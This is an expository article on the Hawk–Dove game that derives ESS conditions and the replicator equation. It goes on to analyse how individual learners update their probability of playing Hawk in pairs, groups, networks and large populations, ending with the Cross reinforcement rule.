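# Updating the probability of playing Hawk over repeated Hawk–Dove contests

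## The Hawk–Dove contest and the replicator equation

The Hawk–Dove game models two individuals contesting a resource such as food, a mate or a territory. Each plays either Hawk, fighting until it wins or is hurt, or Dove, displaying but giving way if the opponent attacks. Biologists use the game to explain why animals of the same species often settle disputes without serious injury, and political scientists call the same structure the game of chicken.

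People and many other animals enter such contests repeatedly, and experience can make them more or less ready to fight. A rule for this adjustment uses an individual's current probability of playing Hawk and information from the latest round to calculate a new probability. Work on such rules usually starts from the replicator equation, which two mathematicians wrote down in 1978 to describe how natural selection changes the mix of behaviours in a population.

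### The contest and its payoffs

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) tried to explain why animals often hold back when they fight. The winner of a fight between two males gains mates or territory, so natural selection ought to produce deadly weapons and unrestrained fighting. Yet the males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks don't attack an opponent that turns away. Maynard Smith and Price looked for an advantage to the individual, whereas the accepted explanation was that restraint protects the species. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, with 60 points for a win and −100 for a serious injury. Hawk, which always fought dangerously, averaged 80 points against "Mouse", which fled as soon as an opponent attacked, but −19.5 against another Hawk. Mouse averaged 19.5 against Hawk.

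Their strategies could react to an opponent's moves within a contest but kept no memory of earlier contests. A learning rule drops that assumption.

Three years later, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) introduced the simple two-action version in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. Contestants either escalate or display, and equally matched contestants have equal chances. V is the value of the resource and C is the cost of losing a fight, with V below C. If both play Hawk, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C. If both play Dove, each has an even chance of getting the resource. If a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the resource and the Dove leaves unhurt with nothing. The table gives the average payoff to the individual whose action is listed on the left, in general and for a running example with V = 4 and C = 10.

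| | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

In biology the unit of payoff is reproductive success. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, saw this as the main justification for applying game theory to animals, because the benefit of food and the harm of injury can then be measured in the same unit. An individual that learns during its lifetime cannot directly observe its future reproductive success. It responds to food, pain or money, so the results below apply to it only to the extent that those signals reflect gains and injuries in the same proportion as V and C.

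Whether to fight depends on the opponent. Against one who plays Hawk with probability q, the two actions have these expected payoffs:

Hawk: q(V − C)/2 + (1 − q)V

Dove: (1 − q)V/2

Subtracting the second from the first gives the payoff gap:

payoff gap = V/2 − qC/2 = (C/2)(V/C − q)

In the running example, Hawk's payoff minus Dove's is 5(0.4 − q), where q is the opponent's probability of playing Hawk. Hawk earns 2 more than Dove against an opponent who never plays Hawk and 3 less against one who always does. The difference falls linearly as q rises and reaches zero at q = V/C = 0.4, where both actions earn 1.2. The formula doesn't include the individual's own probability of playing Hawk, so which action earns more depends only on the opponent's behaviour.

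### Testing the equilibrium

An individual can use a mixed strategy, which means playing Hawk with some probability and making a new random draw in each contest. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. Hawk–Dove has three, as the course notes *Introduction to Game Theory* explain. In two, one player plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. In the third, both play Hawk with probability V/C. A whole population can follow only the third if nothing distinguishes the two contestants, such as one being the owner and the other a newcomer.

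The Nash condition does not guarantee that this mixed equilibrium is stable. When everyone else plays Hawk with probability 0.4, the payoff gap is zero and an individual earns 1.2 whatever it does, so it neither gains nor loses by deviating. Maynard Smith and Price therefore proposed a stronger criterion. A strategy is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, once it is common, no rare alternative can invade it. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) split this criterion into two conditions in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. Let E(p, q) be the payoff to an individual who plays Hawk with probability p against an opponent who plays Hawk with probability q, and let p* be the strategy under test.

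- **Equilibrium condition:** E(p, p*) is no greater than E(p*, p*) for any alternative p.
- **Stability condition:** if the two are equal, then E(p, p) is less than E(p*, p).

The second condition is that, in the rare contests against an invader, a resident must do better than another invader would.

For p* = V/C the equilibrium condition holds with equality against every alternative, so the stability condition has to decide. Two individuals who face the same opponent differ only in how often they play Hawk. The difference in their payoffs is therefore the difference in their probabilities times the payoff gap:

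E(p*, p) − E(p, p) = (V/C − p) × (C/2)(V/C − p) = (C/2)(V/C − p)²

The square is positive for every p other than V/C, so the strategy passes the test. For example, a resident averages −0.8 against an invader who plays Hawk with probability 0.9, while another such invader averages −2.05. A resident averages 2.8 against an invader who never plays Hawk, while another such invader averages 2. The resident does better in the first case by fighting less than the invader, and in the second by fighting more. Neither pure action passes the test, because a rare Hawk among Doves earns 4 while the Doves earn 2, and a rare Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −3.

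The equilibrium probability of playing Hawk falls as the cost of losing a fight, C, rises. Király, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, point out that this probability times C always equals V. Here 0.4 × 10 = 4, and if C doubled to 20, the probability would halve to 0.2.

If V exceeds C, the mixed equilibrium disappears because the payoff gap is positive for every q. Always playing Hawk is then the only ESS. With V = 12 and C = 10, for instance, Hawk earns 1 against Hawk, while Dove earns 0. The contest is now a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone fights and averages 1, although they would average 6 if they all displayed. A learner has little to discover in this game, because playing Hawk more often always raises its expected payoff.

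When V is below C, an average of 40% Hawk can describe two different populations. In one, 40% of individuals always play Hawk and the rest always play Dove. In the other, everyone plays Hawk 40% of the time. Maynard Smith and Parker allow for both. If the population is large and mixes randomly, counting contests cannot distinguish the two, because in both 16% of contests are between two Hawks, 48% between a Hawk and a Dove, and 36% between two Doves. But in the first population a permanent Hawk is injured in 20% of its contests and a permanent Dove in none, while in the second everyone is injured in 8%. Individuals in both populations have the same average payoff of 1.2 per contest.

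The equilibrium fixes the population's average probability of playing Hawk, but not each individual's. When the average is 0.4, Hawk and Dove have the same expected payoff for everyone, so an individual that always plays Hawk has no more reason to change than one that mixes. A population of learners could therefore settle with everyone at 0.4, with half at 0.2 and half at 0.6, or with 40% always playing Hawk and the rest always playing Dove, and the average alone would not show which had happened.

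### The replicator equation

The ESS test identifies a state that resists small invasions, but it does not describe how a population gets there. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, modelled how a population changes over time. They assumed that each individual uses one action for life, that its offspring use the same action, and that an action's payoff is the growth rate of the group using it.

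Let x be the share of Hawks, and let π_H and π_D be the average payoffs of Hawks and Doves. If the number of Hawks grows at rate π_H and the whole population at the average rate, the share of Hawks changes at the difference between the two:

dx/dt = x(π_H − average payoff), where average payoff = xπ_H + (1 − x)π_D

Hawks already make up a fraction x of that average, so their advantage over it is only (1 − x) times their advantage over Doves. With random meetings an opponent plays Hawk with probability x, and the advantage over Doves is then the payoff gap at q = x. Putting these together gives the replicator equation for Hawk–Dove:

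dx/dt = x(1 − x)(C/2)(V/C − x)

The replicator equation can also arise without births and deaths. Taylor and Jonker mention a second mechanism, in which individuals switch to whatever is doing well, and *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (2024) gives the derivation. Suppose an individual meets a user of the other action with probability equal to that action's share, and switches at a rate proportional to the other's payoff advantage, if there is one. When Hawk has the higher payoff, Doves, who make up 1 − x of the population, meet Hawks with probability x and switch at a rate proportional to the payoff gap. When Dove has the higher payoff, Hawks switch to Dove in the same way. The rate of change of x is again x(1 − x) times the payoff gap.

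*Introduction to Game Theory* notes that imitators have to see what others do and what payoffs they receive, which inheritance does not require. The notes include a simulation of a cruder kind of imitation, in which an individual switches to a randomly chosen role model's action whenever that action has the higher expected payoff. With 200 individuals, 20 of them Hawks at the start, V = 2 and C = 3, the share of Hawks rises to about V/C = 2/3. So the equilibrium does not depend on the exact form of the replicator equation, though the path towards it may.

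Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, describe the replicator equation as still the most widely used in evolutionary game theory after half a century. With two actions, the share of Hawks, x, stops changing at x = 0, x = 1 and x = V/C. Between 0 and V/C the payoff gap is positive and x rises, while between V/C and 1 the gap is negative and x falls. Because x changes continuously, it cannot jump past V/C, so every population that starts with both Hawks and Doves converges steadily to V/C.

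The speed of change depends on the current share of Hawks. In the running example, a few Hawks among Doves multiply at rate V/2 = 2, and a few Doves among Hawks multiply at rate (C − V)/2 = 3. The two uniform populations are therefore unstable rest points. An all-Dove population, for example, stays that way only until a Hawk appears. When the share of Hawks is close to 0.4, its distance from 0.4 shrinks at rate V(C − V)/(2C) = 1.2, so it halves about every 0.58 units of time.

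The ESS test and the replicator equation give matching answers because the payoff advantage that protects residents from invaders also returns a disturbed population to equilibrium. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, identified a quantity that rises along every path near an ESS. In the running example it is x^0.4 × (1 − x)^0.6, which has a single peak at x = 0.4. Differentiating its logarithm along the replicator equation gives a growth rate of (C/2)(V/C − x)². This contains the same square as the stability condition, with the population's average in place of the invader's strategy. Taylor and Jonker showed that evolutionary stability and stability under the replicator equation coincide whenever there are only two actions, and constructed a game with three actions where they differ.

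### From a population's share to one individual's probability

Now read the equation differently. Let the changing quantity be one individual's probability p of playing Hawk, so that the two actions compete within the individual as Hawks and Doves compete within a population. The change over one round is then:

new p = p + θ p(1 − p) × (C/2)(V/C − q)

Here q is the opponent's probability of playing Hawk, and θ is the step size, which sets how far p moves in response to one round. In the population equation, x was both the changing share of Hawks and the probability that an opponent plays Hawk, because members of a population meet one another. An individual meets only others, so its own p goes in the first part of the formula and the opponent's q goes in the payoff gap.

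The probability of playing Hawk, p, rises when the payoff gap is positive, meaning that Hawk has a higher payoff than Dove, and falls when the gap is negative. At a given p, doubling the gap doubles the change in p.

The factor p(1 − p) comes from the population model, where a type can spread only if it has members to reproduce and rivals to replace. It is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9. An individual who rarely tries one of the actions therefore adjusts slowly, and one at p = 0 or p = 1 never adjusts, however much it might gain. The factor also slows p as it nears either limit, and in the running example any θ below 1/3 keeps p between 0 and 1.

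Suppose p = 0.2, θ = 0.1 and the opponents also play Hawk with probability 0.2. The payoff gap is 5(0.4 − 0.2) = 1 and p(1 − p) is 0.16, so p rises by 0.1 × 0.16 × 1 = 0.016 to 0.216. If everyone in the population makes the same adjustment, the gap falls to 0.92 in the next round and p rises to about 0.232. It reaches roughly 0.33 after ten rounds and 0.38 after twenty. When p is close to 0.4, each round removes about 12% of the remaining distance.

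When opponents instead play Hawk with probability 0.7, the gap for the same individual is 5(0.4 − 0.7) = −1.5, the step is −0.024, and p falls to 0.176, further from 0.4 than before. This is the right direction, because the best reply to opponents who stay at 0.7 is always to play Dove. Repeated updates would take p towards 0, or towards 1 if opponents stayed at 0.3. A population reaches 0.4 only because its members' adjustments change the opponents that everyone faces, which closes the gap they are all responding to.

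The population result carries over to individual learners only under certain conditions. Börgers and Sarin, in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, compared a classic model of individual learning with biological evolution and gave conditions under which both approach the replicator process as time becomes continuous. Reading the replicator equation as a model of learning is therefore more than an analogy. According to *Reinforcement learning in population games* (2013), however, the ordinary replicator equation describes a population of such learners only if they all start with the same mixed strategy. Otherwise, a model has to track the full distribution of probabilities across the population, not just the average. The result also does not hold when the same two rivals keep meeting and adjusting to each other. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011)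 reports that such a pair drifts to one Hawk and one Dove unless they start out equal.

The payoff gap also cannot be observed in a single round, because it is an average over what opponents might do and over who wins a fight. In the running example, a Hawk that meets a Hawk receives either 4 or −10, never the average of −3, and it does not learn what Dove would have earned unless it can infer this from the opponent's action. The one-round formula is therefore best treated as a benchmark that gives the step an individual would take if it knew V, C and q. Usable rules replace the gap with something observable.

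### What the population earns

It is tempting to suppose that if every individual keeps adjusting in the direction that pays, the population as a whole must come out ahead. Hawk–Dove is a clear counterexample. Each contest distributes one resource between two contestants, which comes to V/2 a head. The only loss is injury. Two Hawks meet in a fraction x² of contests, and one of them then pays C, or C/2 a head. The mean payoff is therefore:

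mean payoff = V/2 − (C/2)x²

*Little Peacemakers* (Bendett and Hadany, 2025) uses the same expression with a baseline fitness of 1 added. The mean payoff is highest when nobody fights. In the running example, it is 2 if everyone plays Dove, 2 − 5 × 0.16 = 1.2 at the equilibrium, and −3 if everyone plays Hawk.

In the step from 0.2 to 0.216, each individual had good reason to play Hawk more often, since Hawk's payoff was 1 higher than Dove's. But once everyone had done so, the mean payoff had fallen from 1.80 to 1.77, and it keeps falling until x reaches 0.4. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets V instead of V/2, but the extra V/2 comes out of the Dove's share and adds nothing to the total, while every additional Hawk makes injuries more likely. When x starts above 0.4, individual and mean payoffs do not conflict in this way. A population that starts at x = 0.8 averages −1.2, and its mean payoff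 climbs to 1.2 as its members fight less. A rising average is therefore a poor test of whether a rule serves the individual who uses it. The proper test compares that individual's payoff with what other behaviour would have earned against the same opponents.

At equilibrium, the population's mean payoff is (V/2)(1 − V/C), which rises as fights become more dangerous. With V = 4, raising C from 10 to 20 increases the mean payoff from 1.2 to 1.6, because the drop in fighting more than offsets the worse injuries.

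Bendett and Hadany also show how the equilibrium can move towards the group's interest. In their model, microbes influence whether the host fights and can pass between contestants, so a microbe may end up in the opponent's body and share in the opponent's gains. If microbes pass in either direction with probability T, the equilibrium share of Hawks drops from V/C to (V/C)(1 − 2T). With V/C = 0.4 and T = 0.25, it would be 0.2. An individual that learns only from its own payoffs does not share in its opponent's gains, and nothing in the replicator step draws it towards universal Dove.

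Anyone who proposes an updating rule has to say what the individual must know to apply it, where the rule comes to rest, and whether behaviour returns to a rest point after a small disturbance. The replicator step requires the payoff gap, and hence V, C and q or some substitute drawn from experience. It stops when p reaches 0 or 1, and also wherever opponents play Hawk with probability V/C, but another rule may stop somewhere else. Whether behaviour returns after a disturbance depends partly on the step size, since in discrete rounds a large θ can carry p past the equilibrium, and even more on who meets whom.

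## Who meets whom: one large population, a fixed pair or a small group

When each animal adjusts its probability of playing Hawk by the replicator step, a large population moves to the mixed equilibrium. If two animals contest the same feeding site day after day and never meet any others, the same rule almost always turns one into a permanent Hawk and the other into a permanent Dove.

To isolate the effect of matching, we assume that both animals respond to the true payoff gap, so luck in fights does not affect them, and that the step size θ is small enough for their probabilities of playing Hawk to change smoothly. One unit of time then stands for 1/θ rounds, or ten rounds if θ = 0.1.

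### A fixed pair

Let p and q be the two animals' probabilities of playing Hawk. Each faces only the other:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(C/2)(V/C − q)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(C/2)(V/C − p)

If both probabilities equal V/C, neither changes. The Jacobian shows what happens after a small disturbance. It is a table of how strongly each rate of change responds to each probability. At the mixed equilibrium it is:

| | Response to p | Response to q |
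|---|---|---|
| **dp/dt** | 0 | −r |
| **dq/dt** | −r | 0 |

Here r = (C/2)(V/C)(1 − V/C), which is 1.2 in the running example. The zeros are there because an animal's own probability does not affect its payoff gap.

The eigenvalues of this matrix, −r and +r, are the rates at which two kinds of disturbance shrink or grow. If both animals become more hawkish by the same amount, both gain by backing down, and the disturbance shrinks at rate 1.2. If one becomes more hawkish and the other less, the first faces a milder opponent and gains by fighting more, while the second faces a fiercer one and gains by fighting less. The difference between them grows at rate 1.2, doubling every 0.58 units of time. This equilibrium is therefore a saddle, which attracts in one direction and repels in another, and only a pair with p exactly equal to q reaches it.

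The Jacobian describes the dynamics only near the equilibrium. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are useful for the rest of the path because the replicator step changes each animal's log-odds at a rate equal to its payoff gap. The difference between the two animals' log-odds therefore changes at rate (C/2)(p − q). The animal that starts out more hawkish stays more hawkish, and the difference in log-odds keeps growing.

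A pair that starts at p = 0.5 and q = 0.45 develops as follows:

| Time | p | q | First animal's payoff | Second animal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 2.37 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 3.61 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 3.96 | 0.02 |

At first both animals play Hawk too often, so both probabilities fall. The second animal's falls faster because its opponent is more hawkish. Shortly before time 0.5, the second animal's probability, q, drops below 0.4. Hawk then becomes the better action for the first animal, whose probability starts to rise from a low of about 0.486. From then on, the first animal plays Hawk more often and the second less often, and each change increases the other's incentive to continue.

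The pair eventually stops fighting, so the average payoff is 2 per player, compared with 1.2 at the mixed equilibrium. The Hawk gets the full 4 and the Dove gets nothing, but the Dove has no reason to change, since fighting a permanent Hawk would earn it −3. The arrangement is also stable against small departures, which shrink at rate V/2 = 2 for the Hawk and (C − V)/2 = 3 for the Dove.

Starting closer together only delays the split. Near the equilibrium, a difference of 0.001 takes about 3.8 units of time to reach 0.1, and a difference of one in a million takes about 9.6. A simulation in which one learner plays against itself can hide the instability, because p and q are then always equal. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) ran such a simulation in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner shifted its preferences in the direction that raises expected payoff, and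 it reached the mixed equilibrium from every starting point.

### Two populations with different roles

The same equations apply to two large populations when members of each meet only members of the other, as with buyers and sellers of houses. Now p is the share of Hawks among the buyers and q the share among the sellers. According to Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, almost every starting point leads to one population of Hawks and one of Doves under any rule that always increases the share of the action with the higher payoff, not just the replicator equation. Laboratory groups have behaved this way when participants could see each action's payoff. Rules based on small samples can instead make a mix of Hawks and Doves stable within each population.

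Whether this happens depends on how often the two populations meet. Arigapudi and colleagues describe a set-up in which an individual meets a member of the other population with probability κ and a member of its own with probability 1 − κ. Under the replicator step, the first population's payoff gap in the running example becomes 5(0.4 − κq − (1 − κ)p), and near the mixed equilibrium the difference between the populations grows at rate 1.2(2κ − 1). This rate is negative when κ is below one half, so the mixed equilibrium is stable if most contests are within a population. It is a saddle if most are between populations.

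Evolution gives a similar result when animals inherit strategies that depend on their role, such as one probability of playing Hawk as the owner of a territory and another as an intruder. In *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (1988, first published in 1980), Selten proved that an ESS of this kind must be pure if the two opponents always have different roles, even if they have incomplete information about each other's role.

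To see why, suppose the residents play Hawk with probability 0.4 in both roles. A mutant always plays Hawk as an owner but behaves like a resident as an intruder. Against residents, mutants and residents both earn 1.2, so we have to apply the stability condition, which compares their payoffs against mutants. In a contest without roles, a mutant would earn less than a resident here, because mutants who fight too often injure one another. With roles, a mutant owner meets only intruders, and mutant intruders still play Hawk with probability 0.4. Against mutants, then, a resident and a mutant both earn 1.2 as owners and −1.2 as intruders. Because these payoffs are also equal, the mixed strategy is not an ESS.

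Another mutant, which plays Hawk as an owner and Dove as an intruder, can spread. Against residents, it also does as well as a resident does, but it averages 2 against its own kind, while a resident averages only 0.8 against it. Geritz (2011) proves more generally that a role-dependent ESS must be a strict Nash equilibrium, in which either side would lower its own payoff by changing strategy alone. A mixed strategy cannot meet this condition because the actions it mixes have equal payoffs.

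Fights can still occur when every role calls for a pure strategy, because two different roles can both call for Hawk. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that the patterns of play an ESS can produce in Selten's model are exactly the strict, symmetric correlated equilibria of the game without roles. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside signal assigns each player a move, and neither gains by playing a different one. In the running example, an individual assigned Hawk must meet a Hawk less than 40% of the time, and one assigned Dove must meet a Hawk more than 40% of the time. One pattern that qualifies has two Hawks in 10% of contests, a Hawk and a Dove in 60%, and two Doves in 30%, which gives a mean payoff of 1.5.

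The fixed pair of learners meets Selten's condition without recognising any roles, because each animal meets only the other and so never faces an opponent that shares its own change in behaviour. Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mutation-bias learning* that, in general, replicator dynamics with separate populations cannot have a stable equilibrium in which everyone mixes and to which play returns after a disturbance. They add a term that pulls each player's probability towards a fixed value at some rate M.

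In the Hawk–Dove pair, a pull towards V/C lowers both eigenvalues by M, so the mixed equilibrium becomes stable once M exceeds 1.2. But an animal would need to know V/C to use this version of the rule. A pull towards any other value moves the resting point, which in general is then not a Nash equilibrium.

### Small groups and networks

Now put N individuals in a group where everyone meets everyone else equally often. Individual i responds to q_i, the average probability of Hawk among the other N − 1 members:

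dp_i/dt = p_i(1 − p_i)(C/2)(V/C − q_i)

Let d_i be the distance of p_i from V/C, and D the average of these distances over the whole group. The other members' average distance is (N·D − d_i)/(N − 1), so near the mixed equilibrium:

dd_i/dt = −r(N·D − d_i)/(N − 1)

Averaging this equation over all members gives dD/dt = −rD. The group's average probability therefore approaches V/C at rate 1.2, whatever the size of the group. Subtracting one member's equation from another's gives:

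d(d_i − d_j)/dt = [r/(N − 1)](d_i − d_j)

Differences between members grow, at rate 1.2/(N − 1) in the running example. The more hawkish of two members faces slightly milder opponents than the other, because it does not face itself. In a large group, one member has little effect on the average that the others face, so this advantage is small and the members specialise slowly.

The same reasoning holds far from the equilibrium. The difference between two members' log-odds changes at rate (C/2)(p_i − p_j)/(N − 1), so the members' order from most to least hawkish never changes. The group cannot cycle either, because one quantity keeps rising until everyone stops adjusting. This quantity is V/2 times the sum of all the probabilities, minus C/(2(N − 1)) times the sum of p_i × p_j over all pairs. Its slope with respect to any member's probability is that member's payoff gap.

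Two members who start with different probabilities of playing Hawk cannot both end up mixing. Both would have to face opponents whose probabilities average exactly V/C, which is possible only if their own probabilities are equal. The group therefore divides into Hawks, who meet other Hawks in less than 40% of their contests, and Doves, who meet Hawks in more than 40%. The members who start out most hawkish become the Hawks. The only exception is when 0.4(N − 1) is a whole number, as in a group of six. One member can then keep an intermediate probability.

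| Group size | Time for a small difference to double | Hawks at the end | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 57 | 40 | 1.24 | 1.19 |

McNamara, Houston and Leimar (2021), in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, proved that Hawks earn more than Doves in any such division. In their simulations, the difference shrank as groups grew. They simulated 1,500 groups of ten with V = 2 and C = 4. Each individual kept a running estimate of what each action had earned and usually chose the one with the higher estimate. In almost every group, about half of all choices were Hawk, the equilibrium proportion, but most individuals chose the same action most of the time. Those who mostly played Dove earned less than the Hawks in their group, but would have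 earned even less by playing Hawk.

This inequality makes an accurate learner exploitable. Suppose one member of a pair values the resource at 6 instead of 4. Its perceived payoff gap is 5(0.6 − q), so if both start at 0.5, it becomes more hawkish while its accurate opponent becomes less so, and it ends up as the Hawk. When McNamara and colleagues let such a bias evolve, it became substantial in small groups but was close to zero in groups of 50, where one individual has little influence on what the others learn. As the bias spread, the mean payoff fell and the Hawks lost their advantage. Natural selection therefore may not favour a rule that finds the best reply to the others' current behaviour, because in a small group an individual also affects how the others will behave later.

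Most animals in a large group do not meet every other member. Madeo and Mocenni (2013), in *A New Mathematical Model for Evolutionary Games on Finite Networks of Players*, extended the replicator equation to this case. In their model, each player has its own mixed strategy and responds to the weighted average of its neighbours' strategies. The equation reduces to the ordinary replicator equation if all players have the same payoffs and start with the same strategy. *A Note on the Pure Nash Equilibria for Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2021) reports that when all players have the same payoffs, the mixed equilibrium is the same on every network, but its stability depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix that records who is connected to whom.

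In Hawk–Dove, those eigenvalues always make the mixed equilibrium unstable on a finite network. Each entry of the matrix is the share of one individual's contests that are against another, and small disturbances change at rates of −r times the matrix's eigenvalues. Nobody meets itself, so the diagonal entries are all zero and the eigenvalues sum to zero. One eigenvalue is 1, which corresponds to everyone shifting together, so at least one other must have a negative real part, and the corresponding pattern of differences between individuals grows.

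How fast differences between individuals grow depends mainly on how many opponents each one has. On a ring of any even number of individuals, where each meets only its two nearest neighbours, differences grow at rate 1.2, as fast as in an isolated pair. On a long ring where each individual has four neighbours, the fastest rate is about 0.67. In a group of 99 where everyone meets everyone else, the rate is 0.012.

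Leimar, Dall and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioural specialization and learning in social networks*, found the same dependence in simulations that included chance. They placed 99 identical learners on ring-shaped networks with different numbers of neighbours and had them play Hawk–Dove with V = 1 and C = 2, and two other games in which an action's reward falls as the action becomes more common. Each learner estimated the value of both actions from its own rewards and tended to choose the one with the higher estimate. They measured specialisation with an index, F, which is the variance of the individual probabilities divided by x(1 − x), where x is their average. F is 0 if everyone has the same probability and 1 if some always play Hawk and the rest always play Dove. A population with half its members at 0.2 and half at 0.6 has an F of 0.17.

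In all three games, specialisation developed fastest when learners had few neighbours and weighted recent rewards heavily. Individuals with few neighbours also kept to the same action for longer. Slow learners with many neighbours remained only weakly specialised, whereas the smooth replicator step would eventually have separated them completely. Leimar and colleagues show this weak specialisation in most detail for a foraging game.

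The difference arises because these learners' probability of playing Hawk depends on the current gap between their two estimates, so it stays extreme only while one action keeps yielding a clearly higher payoff. With two Dove neighbours, Hawk's payoff is 0.5 higher than Dove's, and the learner plays Hawk about 98% of the time. In a fully connected group of 99, the payoff difference is at most about 0.01, which raises the probability only from 50% to 52%. Fast learners in large groups can still look specialised at any one moment, because a few recent wins or losses push their estimates apart, but their preferences don't last as long.

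If animals learn to specialise in this way, the role each one takes should depend on its companions. Leimar and colleagues cite experiments on birds in which some individuals search for food and others exploit what the searchers find. Each bird's habits were consistent while its flock stayed the same and tended to change when it joined a new one.

### One large population

As a group grows, 1.2/(N − 1) approaches zero. In an infinite population, removing one individual does not change the average, so everyone faces the same x and has the same payoff gap. All log-odds then change at the same rate, (C/2)(V/C − x), so the differences between them stay constant. The average goes to V/C, and each individual's final probability depends on its own starting probability and those of the others.

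Two populations can start with the same average probability of playing Hawk, 0.7, but differ in how that probability varies between individuals. In one, everyone starts at 0.7 and ends at 0.4. In the other, half start at 0.5 and half at 0.9, so the odds of playing Hawk are nine times as high in the second half. That ratio stays constant while the average again falls to 0.4, so the first half ends at about 0.16 and the second at about 0.64. If a disturbance then raises some individuals' probabilities and lowers others' without changing the average, they do not return to their earlier values.

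Lahkar and Seymour analysed such populations in *Reinforcement learning in population games*. Their learners use the Cross rule, a simple form of reinforcement learning, and the distribution of probabilities follows what they call the replicator continuity equation. If f(p) is the density of individuals with probability p, its Hawk–Dove form is:

∂f/∂t = −∂/∂p [f × p(1 − p) × (C/2)(V/C − x)]

This equation keeps count of individuals as they move along the scale from 0 to 1. The number at any point changes only because some arrive and others leave, since nobody is born or dies. Averaging over everyone gives the speed of the population as a whole:

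dx/dt = [x(1 − x) − variance of p] × (C/2)(V/C − x)

Variation in players' probabilities slows learning. When everyone has the same probability, the variance is zero and the average, x, follows the ordinary replicator equation. When everyone is at 0 or 1, the variance equals x(1 − x) and nothing changes, even if x is far from V/C.

Inheritance has the opposite effect. Karev (2018), in *Evolutionary games*, studied a population in which each individual inherits a fixed probability of playing Hawk and passes it on to its offspring. The average then follows:

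dx/dt = (variance of p) × (C/2)(V/C − x)

Selection acts on differences between individuals, so it cannot change a population of identical mixers, but it changes a population of pure Hawks and pure Doves at the full replicator speed. If F is Leimar and colleagues' index, selection changes the average probability of playing Hawk at F times the replicator speed, and learning changes it at 1 − F times that speed.

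Selection also does not determine individual strategies. Karev found that if pure Hawks and pure Doves are both present at the start, the average probability of playing Hawk goes to V/C and every inherited strategy survives. In the running example, if equal thirds of the population initially play Hawk with probability 0, 0.5 and 1, they end up as about 44%, 32% and 24% of the population. Different starting shares would lead to different final shares with the same average of 0.4. In the other two-action games that Karev examined, including the prisoner's dilemma, a single pure strategy takes over.

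In *Dynamical selection of Nash equilibria using reinforcement learning*, Nicole and Sollich (2018) found the same ambiguity in a model of traders choosing between markets. They used a learning rule to see which distribution of strategies would emerge, because the equilibrium conditions did not determine it.

When the equilibrium does not pull individuals towards any particular probability of playing Hawk, small features of the learning process can determine the probability each one ends up with. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 learners who met a new random partner at every step. The population average settled at the mixed equilibrium, as the smooth equation predicts, but most individuals came close to always playing Hawk or always playing Dove. Some were still not close to either after 10,000 steps.

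The likely reason is that each learner responded to the opponent it had just met, not to the population average. Its probability of playing Hawk therefore kept drifting after the average had settled, and learning slowed near 0 and 1, which made those values hard to leave. Bouteiller and colleagues point out that permanent partners would also have changed the average, because every pair would have ended with one Hawk and one Dove. The overall share of Hawks would then have been 0.5 whatever the value of V/C.

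## Updating from payoffs received

The replicator step requires the payoff gap, which an animal cannot observe because after a contest it knows only its own action and the payoff it received. At the end of the nineteenth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike concluded from experiments that animals repeat actions that lead to satisfaction and drop actions that lead to discomfort. He called this the law of effect. Payoff-based rules express it as a formula for updating the probability of playing Hawk. The simplest such rule follows the replicator equation on average, but chance can lead an individual to a quite different probability.

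### The Cross rule

The psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller developed a family of these rules in the 1950s, and the economist John Cross applied a simple version to economic behaviour in 1973. Cross's rule first rescales every payoff to a number u between 0 and 1. The probability p of playing Hawk then changes as follows:

After Hawk: new p = p + θu(1 − p)

After Dove: new p = p − θup

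After each contest, the probability of the action just taken rises by a fraction θu of the distance between that probability and 1. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) describes the original version, which has no separate step size θ, so the fraction is u.

Average payoffs in the running example range from −3 to 4, so u = (payoff + 3)/7 puts them on the required scale. An animal that starts at p = 0.5 with θ = 0.1 ends the round at one of four values:

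| Own action | Opponent's action | Payoff | u | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Dove | 4 | 1 | 0.550 |
| Hawk | Hawk | −3 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Dove | Hawk | 0 | 3/7 | 0.479 |
| Dove | Dove | 2 | 5/7 | 0.464 |

A costly fight leaves p unchanged, because the worst payoff is scaled to zero and a scaled payoff of zero has no effect. A Dove that loses the resource to a Hawk becomes more likely to play Dove, even though it got nothing. Hawk therefore becomes less likely only after the animal plays Dove and receives a scaled payoff above zero.

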